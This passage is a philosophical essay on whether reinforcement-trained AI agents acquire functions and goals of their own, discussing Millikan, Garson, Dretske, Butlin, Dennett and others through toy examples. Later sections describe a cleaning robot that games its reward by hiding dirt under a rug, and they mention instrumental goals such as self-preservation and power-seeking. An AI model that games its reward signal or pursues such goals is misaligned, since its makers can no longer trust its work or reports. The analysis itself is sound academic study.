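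Their conclusion seems right, but optimisation can't be the reason. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl minimises its height, but being at the bottom isn't the ball's function. For Millikan, a thing's function depends on whether it exists because earlier things like it had a certain effect. Suppose mutations in moths tended to be helpful, so that in sooty woods more of the mutants were dark. As long as birds ate more of the pale moths, dark wings would still have spread partly because they hid earlier moths. Directed mutation would undermine this explanation only if it accounted for the whole change, so that the moths would have turned dark even if birds had eaten both colours equally.

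*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) answers the same objection by comparing gradient descent to selective breeding, in which people control how the offspring vary. Biology therefore already includes selection on variation that isn't wholly random. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because a breeder chooses which dogs mate but not which mutations the puppies have, whereas gradient descent determines the changes themselves.

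A better answer for training by reward is that the robot's *actions* vary by chance, even though the changes to its weight don't. At even odds, chance decides whether the robot goes left or right, and the algorithm has no information in advance about which way is better. It strengthens a disposition only after a move that was rewarded, which is also how animals learn by trial and error. A network that learns from labelled examples is less like natural selection in this respect, because each label already contains the correct answer.

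### Functions without copying

The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. Butlin (2022) explains Shea's reasons in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Shea lists processes that can *stabilise* a feature, or make it persist because of its effects, rather than seeking one definition that covers every function. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it develops and adjusts complex systems in nature, and because it enables organisms to bring about outcomes reliably in varying conditions, often by using representations.

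Shea's list simply leaves out the break in the leaking gas hose, although the break also persists because of its effects. One reason to exclude it is that learning and natural selection can build one improvement on another, while the break never gets better at leaking. Butlin points out that machine learning can also produce complex and cumulative adaptations. By this standard, a network that has learned to play a difficult game is a much clearer case than a robot with one weight.

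*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) offers a single definition of function. A trait has the function of doing whatever helped it reproduce more than its rivals in a population, or outlast them. Garson calls outlasting rivals *differential retention*, and it doesn't require copying.

Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Most cells in one layer of a kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If experimenters covered one eye from birth, after a few months most of these cells responded only to the other eye. Disuse alone doesn't explain this change, because in kittens that couldn't see with either eye, the cells went on responding to both. So the connections from the open eye must have displaced those from the covered eye. Garson concludes that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because they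 survived by carrying it.

Garson argues that people accept theories like Millikan's because these theories distinguish functions from lucky accidents, allow for malfunction and explain why a trait is there. A theory based on differential retention does all three too, so he thinks it is arbitrary to require copying.

Requiring a population may not be arbitrary if it avoids assigning functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away sooner than hard ones, yet withstanding the waves isn't the function of hardness. Garson argues that scattered rocks don't form a population, because the survival of one makes no difference to the others. Karen Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that most members of a proper population affect one another, whereas a rock in a pile affects only its neighbours. However, Roloff (2023), in *Populations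 of Neurons and Rocks?*, notes that in a pile of three, every rock may touch every other. Roloff also asks where a population of nerve cells ends, since two cells that compete with each other may also compete with the rest of the brain, and even with the brains of rival animals.

The robot's dispositions satisfy Garson's requirement more neatly than nerve cells do, because the probabilities of going left and going right add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. The robot's training therefore differs from learning by Hebb's rule, under which two nerve cells become more likely to be active together if one has often activated the other. Garson denies that Hebb's rule creates functions by itself, because one connection can strengthen without another weakening.

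An update to a large network changes many weights at once, and no weight has to shrink for another to grow. So on Garson's theory, it is easier to see how training could give functions to dispositions to act than to single weights. Garson means his theory to cover biological functions, not artefact functions, so he isn't committed to saying that training gives robots functions. But if differential retention is enough to create functions in a kitten, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be enough in a robot, unless the involvement of designers makes a difference.

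### What Millikan's own definition allows

Millikan's full 1984 definition, which Roloff quotes, is stricter than Garson's because the item has to belong to a family of copies, or of things produced by copied mechanisms. It also makes precise her requirement of a contrast with competitors. A feature that the family shares must have helped some of the item's ancestors produce the effect. As a result, the feature and the effect must have tended to occur together in a set that also included things without the feature, and that correlation must help explain why the item exists.

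B is a copy of A only if B resembles A in some respect because A was that way, and B would have been different if A had been different. A photocopy meets both conditions. Your left arm isn't a copy of your parents' left arms, because you would have been born with two arms even if your parents had lost theirs. It belongs to a family only because copied genes produce arms.

The robot's moves seem to pass the test. Its second move to the right resembles its first partly because the first was to the right and was rewarded. If moving left had been rewarded instead and the robot had gone left first, its next move would more likely have been to the left. The dependence is loose, since the first reward only raised the probability of moving right from 0.50 to 0.62. But Millikan treats trial-and-error learning as copying earlier behaviour.

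The other conditions also hold. Across all the robot's moves, going right was correlated with reward, and that correlation helps explain why the robot now goes right more often. If both directions had been rewarded equally and the robot had drifted into going right anyway, the habit would have had no function.

Not everyone accepts that repeating a rewarded act is copying. Garson gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry attracts its father better than a softer one. He finds it more natural to say that the infant has retained one disposition over another than that it has copied the cry, and he thinks retention is enough to give the disposition a function.

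Millikan's definition gives the robot's weight no direct function, because training changed the same weight from 0.5 to 0.88 rather than making a copy of it. Nor does it give one to the kitten's surviving connections, or to anything else that training stabilises without copying. These things can only have *derived* proper functions, as the chameleon's brown skin does. If the training algorithm has the function of producing policies that earn reward, a policy it produces can inherit the function of earning reward.

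Roloff notes that nothing can derive a function from a mechanism that has none. The learning mechanisms in a kitten's brain got their functions from evolution, while a training algorithm got its function from the people who wrote it and from the earlier algorithms they copied.

So it matters whether Garson is right that retention is enough for a direct function. Roloff argues that functions from retention alone would be marginal at best, because a trait can't spread where nothing reproduces. The most that can happen is that its rivals disappear. Whatever persists also keeps nearly all its properties, so its survival explains why that individual still exists, but not why it has this trait rather than another.

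These are good points about rocks and perhaps about nerve cells, but they don't fit training very well. The robot's disposition to go right grew from 0.50 to 0.71, rather than merely outlasting the disposition to go left. Roloff does discuss crystals that grow at different speeds, but remains neutral about whether a trait can spread in this way. His other point applies even less here. The updates changed the robot's disposition at the fork and left its wheels and battery as they were, so they explain why the robot has this disposition rather than another.

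### Dretske's conditions for action

None of this shows that the robot has a goal. A heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything, and the same is true of an antibody. When an antibody meets the foreign body it fits, the immune system multiplies it, and Garson counts this as a selection process that creates functions.

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered an account of what more an agent needs. He considered an action to be behaviour that thought governs, and he tried to explain this without assuming that we already know what a thought is. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it and:

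1. states of type R correlate with some feature E of the environment;
2. the system has learned to produce B when it is in R; and
3. it learned this partly because R correlates with E.

For example, a bird that pecks at various things finds that red pellets taste good. It has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in front of it, and learning connects this state to pecking. The connection forms because the state correlates with red pellets. According to Dretske, the state thereby comes to represent red pellets, and the bird pecks because it thinks red pellets are there.

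A thermostat also has an inner state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but it didn't learn this response. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant, change colour at the height of summer, and evolution set up the connection between the season and the change. Daniel Dennett asked why it should matter that such a connection comes from learning rather than from evolution or design. One can reply that plants and thermostats would count as agents if learning weren't required, but Butlin admits that this reply is unsatisfying. He suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew.

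In 1993, Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and whatever comes from learning isn't artificial. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks in his 1988 book.

Butlin's own objection is that some trained networks satisfy Dretske's conditions too easily. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigned a probability to every category, and the algorithm compared the probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the weights. After enough images, some pattern of activity in the network correlated with pandas. This pattern caused the output "panda", and training had preserved that connection because the pattern correlated with pandas, so all three of Dretske's conditions hold. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue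 any goal, and Butlin thinks it has only the function of classifying images.

Someone who agrees with Dretske could insist that labelling a panda is a very simple action. Butlin's case against this depends on the impression that AlexNet isn't an agent but a program that learns to play a game is one. The impression carries more weight if a real difference between the two explains it.

### What an action makes possible

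There are at least two such differences. AlexNet's feedback contains the correct answer, whereas a program that learns from rewards receives only the reward for its last action. The program's moves in a game also affect the positions it faces later, unlike AlexNet's answers, which have no effect on which image comes next. To do well over a whole game, the program must learn which moves lead to positions in which it can score.

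Butlin therefore requires learning to be sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value that an output has because of what it leads to. On his *instrumental view*, a system is an agent if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

1. It gives at least some of its outputs only to certain inputs, and it came to do so through a process that includes learning.
2. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences this process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

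*Q-learning* is a method of this kind. For each state *s* and action *a*, the algorithm keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the *temporal-difference error*:

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, *a′* is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is the discount factor.

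In a simple example, an agent is in a hallway with two doors. The left door immediately gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. The right door gives no reward but leads to a room with a lever that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each update changes an estimate by the full error.

When the agent tries the left door, its estimate for that door becomes 2. When it first tries the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, so the estimate stays at 0. It then pulls the lever, and its estimate for the lever becomes 10. Back in the hallway, it still prefers the left door, and it will try the right one again only if the algorithm makes it explore. When it tries the right door again, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate is now 9 for the right door and 2 for the left, so from then on the agent goes right.

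Credit for the reward has passed back from the lever to the door. How much the agent favours the later reward depends on γ, and if γ were below 0.2, it would take the earlier reward of 2 instead.

In 2015, DQN ("deep Q-network") combined Q-learning with a neural network and reached human-level performance on Atari games. It received the pixels on the screen, and its reward was the game score. The researchers trained it on each game separately, and it lost its ability to play one game when they trained it on another. They didn't give DQN the true value of each move, so it had to estimate it. Its estimate for a move that earned no points could still rise if the move was necessary for reaching a high-scoring position. Butlin counts DQN as an agent for this reason.

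An agent can satisfy Butlin's conditions without representing what its actions lead to. In Monte Carlo control, the system goes through many episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action in each state. It doesn't record which state an action led to, but the later states affect the totals. The policy-gradient rule can work the same way in a task with many steps, if *R* stands for all the reward that follows a move and not just the reward for the move itself.

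Butlin holds that this kind of learning gives a goal to the system as a whole. A weight or disposition has the function of producing the effect that led training to preserve it. But a goal is a standard for a series of actions, so only something that acts over a whole episode can have one.

### Bandits and planners

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a system chooses repeatedly among options that give random rewards, and has to learn which option is best. Its choices don't change the options it faces next, so Butlin says that systems for solving these problems are not generally agents. Likewise, no move by the robot at the fork affects what it can do afterwards, so the robot has no goal in Butlin's sense, although its disposition to go right may have a function.

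This verdict may be too strict for some bandit systems. Trying an option that looks poor can provide information that improves later choices, and a system that learned to explore for this reason would be doing one thing for the sake of another. Usually, though, a programmer sets in advance how much the system explores, and Butlin's "generally" allows for exceptions.

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire would make the effect on later states irrelevant. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to treat it as a reward, so that representing it produces a learning signal. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* applies the theory to reinforcement learning and supports it with Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who can't move but feel hope when the sun shines and despair when it doesn't. If they desire sunshine, desire doesn't require the ability to act. But they don't pursue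 sunshine, so even if Schroeder is right about desire, it doesn't follow that a bandit system has a goal.

A *planner* calculates the best policy from a model of the environment that a programmer supplied. In the hallway, it would compare 9 with 2 and open the right door the first time. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it has learned nothing and has little autonomy. He does count R-Max as an agent. This algorithm builds its own tables of what each action leads to and how much reward each state gives, then looks a fixed number of steps ahead.

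This result is uncomfortable because a planner and a system running R-Max could end up with the same tables, perform the same calculation and open the same door, yet only one of them would have a goal. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) suggests a different dividing line, claiming that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. A planner with a supplied model seems to have this ability, while DQN seems to lack it because it estimates what an action is worth without predicting what will happen.

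### Whether instrumental learning is enough

A thermostat could learn by Q-learning, with a reward that is high when the house is warm in the evening and drops with every unit of fuel burned. It might learn to start heating an hour before the family comes home. This thermostat meets Butlin's conditions for agency, but an ordinary one does not. There is a real difference between the two, even if some people will find this result absurd. The ordinary thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold, while the learning one heats an empty house because of what this leads to later.

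Parts of brains pose a harder problem. Butlin says it would count in favour of his account if most animals turned out to be agents and most systems within organisms did not, but he leaves this test for later work. If a brain region learns from dopamine to produce signals that later lead to reward, it seems to satisfy the conditions by itself, so it would be a second agent inside the animal. The region also has an environment, which includes the rest of the animal, so it can't be ruled out on the grounds that only the whole animal interacts with one.

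It is also unclear what the agent's goal would be. Suppose that after the agent in the hallway has learned to go right, someone disconnects the lever so that it gives no reward. A planner whose model includes the change opens the left door at once. The Q-learning agent still has an estimate of 9 for the right door. It goes right, pulls the lever and gets nothing, so its estimate for the lever falls to 0. But its estimate for the door is still 9, so it goes right again on the next visit, and that estimate falls only then.

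Psychologists draw a similar distinction in animals between *goal-directed* and *habitual* behaviour. A habit can continue for a while after its result stops being worth having. Butlin says that his account isn't meant to capture this distinction, or what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he gives a higher status to systems that search ahead with a model of their environment, and says that one may reasonably describe them as acting for reasons.

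So instrumental learning seems to be enough for a modest kind of goal. The agent goes through the right door because doing so led to more reward over the episode, and by that standard going left would be a mistake. AlexNet's answers have no such further purpose. But this kind of goal is less than a directive representation in Millikan's sense, which would have to correspond to a particular outcome. The agent's estimate for the right door is 9 because of the lever's reward, and if the room had contained a button with a reward of 10 instead, the estimate would have been the same. A network like DQN may also contain states that stand for particular outcomes and guide it towards them, but learning from delayed rewards doesn't show that it does.

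## Whether the designer's intentions make an agent's goals merely derived

The agent in the hallway learned to go through the right door because a lever behind it gave a reward of 10. A programmer decided what the lever would give, so perhaps the agent has no goal of its own and only carries hers. The argument has two premises:

1. People chose the agent's reward function.
2. If a thing has a purpose because someone else chose it, the purpose belongs to that other person.

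It follows that the agent's goals belong to whoever chose its reward function, provided that choosing the rewards amounts to choosing the goals.

The second premise is false as it stands. Suppose a mother decides that her son will love the cello. She takes him to concerts and praises him when he practises, and by fifteen he would rather play than do anything else. He wants to play because she chose that he should, and she used rewards to bring it about. But the desire is his, and if she later decides that he should study law instead, he will still want to play the cello.

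Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why another person's choice makes the program's purpose derived but not the boy's. The obvious difference is that the program is an artefact.

### Aristotle on nature and artefacts

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from their makers and users. It starts from Aristotle's distinction in the *Physics* between things that exist by nature and things that exist by craft. An oak has an internal source of its characteristic changes. It grows, feeds and produces acorns because of what it is. A wooden bed can burn, but only because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it loses its shape, someone else has to restore it. The oak's ends are therefore intrinsic, whereas a bed is for sleeping on because its makers and users impose that end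 on it.

Silicon conducts electricity by its nature, but it has no natural tendency to serve customers or maximise a reward. Fourie says people impose these ends through design, training and deployment. He accepts that AI systems may have rich internal dynamics and even modify themselves, but thinks this happens within constraints that come from outside.

An AI system contains other artefacts, and people can impose a different purpose at each level. Chips make up a computing system, which runs a trained model, which a company turns into a service. A developer might train a model to give long, thorough answers, and a company might then use it to serve customers who want short ones.

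A thing whose ends are all imposed can still do things its makers didn't have in mind. Fourie explains this using Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. If something is to be a bed, it must be stable and roughly level. These requirements follow from the end someone has imposed, not from the nature of wood. Similarly, if training rewards a system for planning far ahead, and the system then operates where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources even though nobody gave it that goal.

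AI researchers call such goals *instrumental* because they serve some further goal. The researchers worry especially about self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Fourie thinks that some instrumental goals also arise by accident, when separate causes happen to meet. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market and runs into someone who owes him money. Either way, Fourie says, developers can only manage instrumental goals, for instance by making systems plan less far ahead, because they can't remove them like a bug.

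Fourie is right that an unwanted instrumental goal doesn't show that a system has purposes of its own. A chess program may protect its queen only because this helps it win, and winning may still be its makers' goal. But hypothetical necessity concerns only what an end requires, not how the requirement gets met. When a house needs bricks, the builder works this out and fetches them. In the hallway, nobody had to work out that the right door led to the best reward. The agent tried both doors, and the updates that followed its own moves gave it the disposition to go right.

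The agent changes partly because of what it does, although by a rule that people wrote, so it doesn't fit neatly on the bed's side of Aristotle's distinction. Fourie could reply that people imposed this rule, but an acorn also got its way of growing from something else, its parent tree. The oak is natural because the source of its changes is now inside it, wherever that source came from.

### Dretske's argument about learning

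Dretske held that genuine intelligence depends on learning. Butlin reports that in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), Dretske denied that artificial intelligence could be genuine, on the grounds that nothing learned is artificial. A thermostat turns on the heating because of what an engineer knows about cold rooms, not because of anything it has learned.

Dretske had a more general reason for excluding what the engineer knows. He wanted something like a recipe for a mind, and a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. A recipe for thought therefore can't include anyone's interpretations, even other people's, since that would be like making one person's candy out of another's. The passage appears in *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi.

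This is a reason to deny thoughts to thermostats, but it's hard to see how it applies to a machine that learns. Dretske himself wrote to Dennett that one could in principle build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the moment it was created. If so, the 1993 conclusion depends on whether "artificial" describes the machine or its skills. A pearl farmer puts a bead into an oyster so that the oyster will coat it. The pearl is artificial in that the farmer arranged for it, but the oyster made the coating. Likewise, a machine can be artificial while its skills come from its own learning.

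Reward doesn't bring the designer's attitudes back into the recipe, even though a reward function expresses what she wants. In Dretske's terms, she is the cook, and her intention isn't one of the ingredients. Suppose the programmer had wanted the agent to take the left door, which gives a reward of 2. She meant to give the lever a reward of 1, which would have made the right door worth only 0.9 to the agent, but she typed 10 by mistake. Training would have gone exactly as it did, because the agent learns from the number and not from what she meant by it.

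*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, suggests that designers can play an even larger part. A machine might acquire a new state that represents something, or a state it already had might come to represent something. Engineers could therefore install states that are destined to acquire particular meanings. For example, an engineer might put a unit into a robot knowing that, after a few days in a certain building, the unit will respond to ramps and help the robot steer around them. If the unit then represents ramps, the engineer's foresight doesn't make the meaning hers, just as a teacher who knows what her pupils will learn from an experiment doesn't do their learning for them.

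Learning may not be the right place to draw the line, however. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp boundary between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which it can misrepresent. Many trained networks have something like this boundary, at the point when developers stop adjusting the weights. But this doesn't answer Dennett's objection. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. If a learned state can get its meaning from being kept because it worked, an innate state should be able to get its meaning the same way over the history of the species.

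### Dennett's vending machine and survival robot

Dennett denies that there is a line between purposes that are our own and purposes we owe to a designer. When his coin-testing machine is moved to Panama, a US quarter counts as a slug, but he adds that it matters why the machine is there. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, the machine is right to accept the very first one. If it got there by mistake, accepting that first coin means nothing until somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

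Dennett kept the example simple because, as he explained in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he wanted a case in which everyone would agree that no deep fact settles which coins the machine accepts in error. He then challenged his opponents to say what feature of more sophisticated systems brings in different principles.

His more sophisticated system is a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years. A fixed building couldn't move if someone decided to run a motorway through it, so you build a giant robot with the capsule inside. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to find its own energy, anticipate danger and make its own plans. It may meet robots carrying other sleepers, and will have to decide whether to cooperate with them.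 It might spend a century on a project you would think foolish, or another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you.

The designer argument implies that none of the robot's goals are its own, because you built it to keep yourself alive. Dennett then compares the robot with us, drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't look for food or run from predators, but natural selection has produced bodies that do these things and so pass the genes on. If the robot has no goals of its own because it was designed to serve something else, then neither do we.

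Dennett accepts this result and concludes that human intentionality is derived, though real. One could equally argue that if we are sure our goals are our own, and we too came from a process that designed us for something else's benefit, then such an origin can't be what prevents the robot's goals from being its own. Both arguments assume that natural selection is enough like a designer for the comparison to work.

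### Replies to Dennett

Dennett admitted that it is odd to say our intentionality derives from our genes, since genes only behave *as if* they wanted things and have no intentionality to pass on. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa discuss this admission in *Defending Non-Derived Content*. They hold that street signs and sentences get their content from thoughts. If thoughts instead got their content from language, language would have content that it didn't get from anything else, which Dennett says cannot exist. Adams and Aizawa also accept that human development may produce innate representations, but deny that these are *for the genes*, because genes don't use them.

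Dennett thinks natural selection and engineers differ only in degree. Some engineers are brilliant, while others habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them. But even a dull engineer represents a bridge before it exists, whereas natural selection, as Dennett himself says, never represents anything. A bridge's purpose can therefore consist in what its engineer intended, but no purpose of ours can consist in what natural selection intended. Adams and Aizawa seem right that Dennett hasn't shown that our thoughts have derived meaning in the way street signs do.

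The robot still differs from the street sign. A street sign has meaning for the people who read it, whereas the robot uses its maps and plans itself, to find energy and stay out of danger. Nobody else reads them, since its owner will be unconscious until 2401. If innate representations in a human brain aren't for the genes because genes don't use them, the robot's representations aren't for its sleeping owner either. Adams and Aizawa also concede, as Menary (2010) points out, that derived and underived representations don't differ in content. So even if the robot's goals were derived, they would still be to find energy and avoid danger.

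*Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay 2006) makes a different objection, that a purpose isn't derived merely because something external helps to explain it. Someone's care not to spill coffee helps to explain why his shirt is white, but we wouldn't call the whiteness derived. A computer's purposes are derived because the programmer's design is *sufficient* to explain what the computer is for. For our purposes to be derived in the same way, natural selection would have to be sufficient to explain what our minds are for. Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it is.

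The first argument comes from Elliott Sober, who argued that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. The other dies, while the one with the trait has a daughter who inherits it. The mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and her uncle's death made no difference to that. Nanay admits that this argument is controversial, since Karen Neander and others think that selection does help to explain such traits when changes accumulate over generations.

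Nanay's second reason is that design and natural selection explain function in structurally different ways. This corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it to open them. But natural selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not on yours, so their history can explain your heart's function only if your heart is of the same type as theirs. If we define the type by function, the explanation is circular. If we define it by shape, we exclude malformed hearts. If we define it by descent, an eagle's wing is of the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, because the genes for one are copies of the genes for the other. Nanay says that counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because we would have to know when the function changed to know which ancestors are recent.

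If this circularity objection worked, it would refute Millikan's account of hearts as well as Dennett's account of minds. But the circle seems avoidable. We can take a fixed number of generations and ask what the forelimbs of an eagle's ancestors did in that time that helped such forelimbs persist. They enabled flight, and we can say so without first deciding which forelimbs to call wings. The same method gives the eagle's eye the function of seeing, and it doesn't matter that the eyes of ancient amphibians had that function too.

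Training by reward avoids both difficulties. The agent in the hallway changed because of its own moves, so the individual with the history is also the one with the function, as with the corkscrew. The rewards also changed the agent's dispositions instead of eliminating its rivals.

Nanay's definition of a derived purpose also makes it harder to call a trained agent's goals derived. Suppose a company rewards two identical robots in different buildings for delivering coffee. One learns to wait for the lift, and the other learns to follow people through the security doors. The programmer's work is the same in both cases, so it isn't sufficient to explain why one robot seeks out lifts and the other seeks out people. Nanay remarks that denying that AI systems' intentionality is derived at all becomes more promising as they acquire impressive capacities without built-in routines. But the programmer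 chose to reward coffee delivery, so one might still call the goal of delivering coffee derived.

### Two meanings of "derived"

On Millikan's theory, the first person ever to want to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots as horns has a desire with a *derived* proper function. But nobody else intends her to do this, and she wants to do it whether or not anyone interprets her that way.

A new kind of hammer also has a derived proper function, which it gets from its inventor's intention. If "derived" means only that a thing gets its function from whatever produced it, then a desire, a hammer and a trained agent's goal are all equally derived. To show that the agent's goal is merely borrowed, one has to show that it is derived in a stricter sense: that it has its purpose *only because* someone else intends or uses it for that purpose.

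We can test whether a purpose derives from a designer's intention by changing the intention and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a sculptor makes an exact replica of a hammer, in wood and steel, to display in a gallery. The replica isn't for driving nails, although it would drive them well. A different intention gives the same kind of object a different purpose. In the case of the mistyped reward, the programmer intended the agent to go left. The agent goes right and pulls the lever, for the same reason it would have if she had meant to type 10. If it has the goal of reaching the lever's reward, that goal can't be derived from her intentions, because she never intended the agent to pursue it.

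The agent goes right because going right led to the lever, which is a reason to think it has a goal and not just a fault. A clock that runs slow because the clockmaker cut a gear badly has only a fault, since nothing that running slow led to explains why it runs slow. If someone moved the lever to a room behind the left door, the agent would learn to go left after some more training, whereas the clock wouldn't adjust anything to stay slow.

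### The sheepdog

People have shaped sheepdogs as deliberately as any animal. They have bred the dogs for generations, and a handler still trains each young dog by letting it carry on when it circles the flock and stopping it when it rushes at the sheep. When the handler sends the dog up a hill, he intends it to bring the sheep down. So the dog's herding has a history of selection and a history of learning, and people intended it at each stage.

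A purpose doesn't always belong to whoever chose it. Shepherds bred dogs to herd because they wanted their sheep gathered, but the dogs want to gather them too, and that urge is their own. Suppose the breeders had never cared about sheep and had kept the best herders only to win bets at the village fair. The same dogs would have had the same puppies, which would have grown up with the same urge. A dog's *job*, unlike its urge, depends on what people intend. When a farmer sells his flock and keeps the dog as a pet, it stops being a working dog but still has the urge to herd.

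A critic could object that shepherds redirected ends the dog already had, while a network that starts with random weights has no ends for training to redirect. The dog's ancestors stalked and chased prey to feed themselves long before anyone bred them for herding.

Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, gives a reason to take this objection seriously. She argues that not all purposes in biology are intrinsic, because organisms that live together often serve one another's ends, but that they do so in a fundamentally different way from artefacts. If this applies to dogs and shepherds, a dog can herd for the shepherd's benefit without serving the shepherd in the way a hammer does.

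A dog is a living thing with needs and a program isn't, which may well be an important difference. But people chose herding for the dog just as they chose the reward for the program, so the difference isn't about who chose the purpose. If the urge to herd is the dog's own because the dog is a living thing with needs, then the program has no goals of its own because it isn't alive. It would still have none if it had come together by chance, without a designer. This argument may succeed, but it doesn't need a premise about the designer.

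### When two functions conflict

A trained policy can therefore have two functions. One is the purpose its makers intend for it, as with any tool. The other is the function of its dispositions, which is to do whatever led training to retain them. In the coffee robot the two functions agree, since the makers want people to get coffee and training retained the moves that brought it to them. The second function is no less real when the two agree, just as a dog that herds exactly as its handler wishes still has its own urge to herd.

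The functions can differ when the rewards don't match what the makers want. Suppose a handler praises his dog every time it brings back a stray, and the dog learns to let sheep wander off so that it can fetch them. The handler intends the dog to keep the flock together, but that doesn't mean the dog lets the sheep go in order to keep them together.

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever its camera sees no dirt, and the robot learns to sweep dirt under the rug. The robot fails at the function its makers intended, which is to clean the floor. But its disposition to use the rug performs the function it acquired in training, since training retained it for keeping dirt out of the camera's view. Whether the robot is working properly therefore depends on which function is meant. The intended function explains why the owner is entitled to a refund, while the acquired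 function better predicts what the robot will do in another room with rugs.

Dennett would say that when two interpretations are both well supported, no further fact determines what the thing is really for. He also denies that a maker's intention automatically settles its function, since someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. On Millikan's theory, we don't have to choose one real function, because an agent can have one function that comes from its makers' intentions and another that comes from its training. We can find out about the first by asking the makers and about the second by examining what happened in training.

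Fourie could count both functions as imposed, since people also set the reward. But then "imposed" would include an end that nobody intended and that the makers would have prevented if they had foreseen it. Such an end came from outside the robot, as the boy's love of the cello came from outside him, but it doesn't derive from anyone's intentions. It may still not be a goal, since a disposition can have a function without the whole system pursuing anything. If the robot does pursue something when it sweeps dirt under the rug, however, its makers' intentions are a poor guide to what that is.

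The two functions also change in different ways. A vending machine can get a new function just by being put to a new use. If the company sells its cleaning robot to a museum that wants to display it as a warning about badly chosen rewards, the robot gets a new purpose as soon as it is sold. But if someone switches it on in the gallery, it will still sweep dirt under the nearest rug until somebody retrains it.

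## What a reward-trained agent was selected to do

The cleaning robot sweeps dirt under the rug because, in training, this kept dirt out of the camera's view and so led to reward. Both effects helped preserve the habit, so it isn't obvious which one the habit is for. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem with frogs.

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond, that is usually a fly, which the frog can eat. The frog snaps when part of its visual system goes into a certain state, which might represent a fly, food or just a small dark moving thing. The frog also snaps at a black bead dangled in front of it. This is a mistake if the state represents food, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing.

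Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether the frog's detector state represents flies or small dark moving things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumed for simplicity that the small dark moving things in the frog's habitat were reliably flies, so snapping at either would have been equally good for the frog. We could then describe the detector's function either way, and what the state represents isn't a fact about the frog if it depends on which description we choose.

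### Selection of and selection for

The standard reply to Fodor uses a distinction that Elliott Sober drew in 1984. His example was a toy full of balls, with holes that let only the smallest ones drop to the bottom. The smallest balls are all green. When a child shakes the toy, there is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom. But there is selection *for* being small, because the balls' size let them through and their colour made no difference. Similarly, there was selection for the heart's pumping but not for its thumping.

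Two features that always occur together can still play different roles in selection. Even if every creature with a heart also has a kidney, as Fodor assumed, hearts and kidneys do different things.

But this doesn't decide the frog's case, because frogs got food *by* snapping at small dark moving things, so both features made a difference. Neander gives the example of a gene in antelopes that changed the shape of their haemoglobin. This helped them take up more oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where richer pasture improved their chance of surviving. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, since each was a means to the next.

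Millikan looks at what the frog's prey-catching system, the consumer of the state, needed to do its job. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food in front of it, so the state represents food, and the frog is wrong about the bead. Critics object that the frog also gained nothing if the fly carried a disease or a hungry crow was nearby, so on Millikan's theory the state would have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow around".

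Neander looks instead at what puts the visual system into the state. A frog's eye can't detect whether a thing is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured frogs for responding to nutrition. It favoured them for responding to small dark moving things, and that is what the state represents. The eye also responds to the light they reflect, but only as a means of responding to the things themselves. On Neander's theory, the frog is right about the bead, though it can still make mistakes. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

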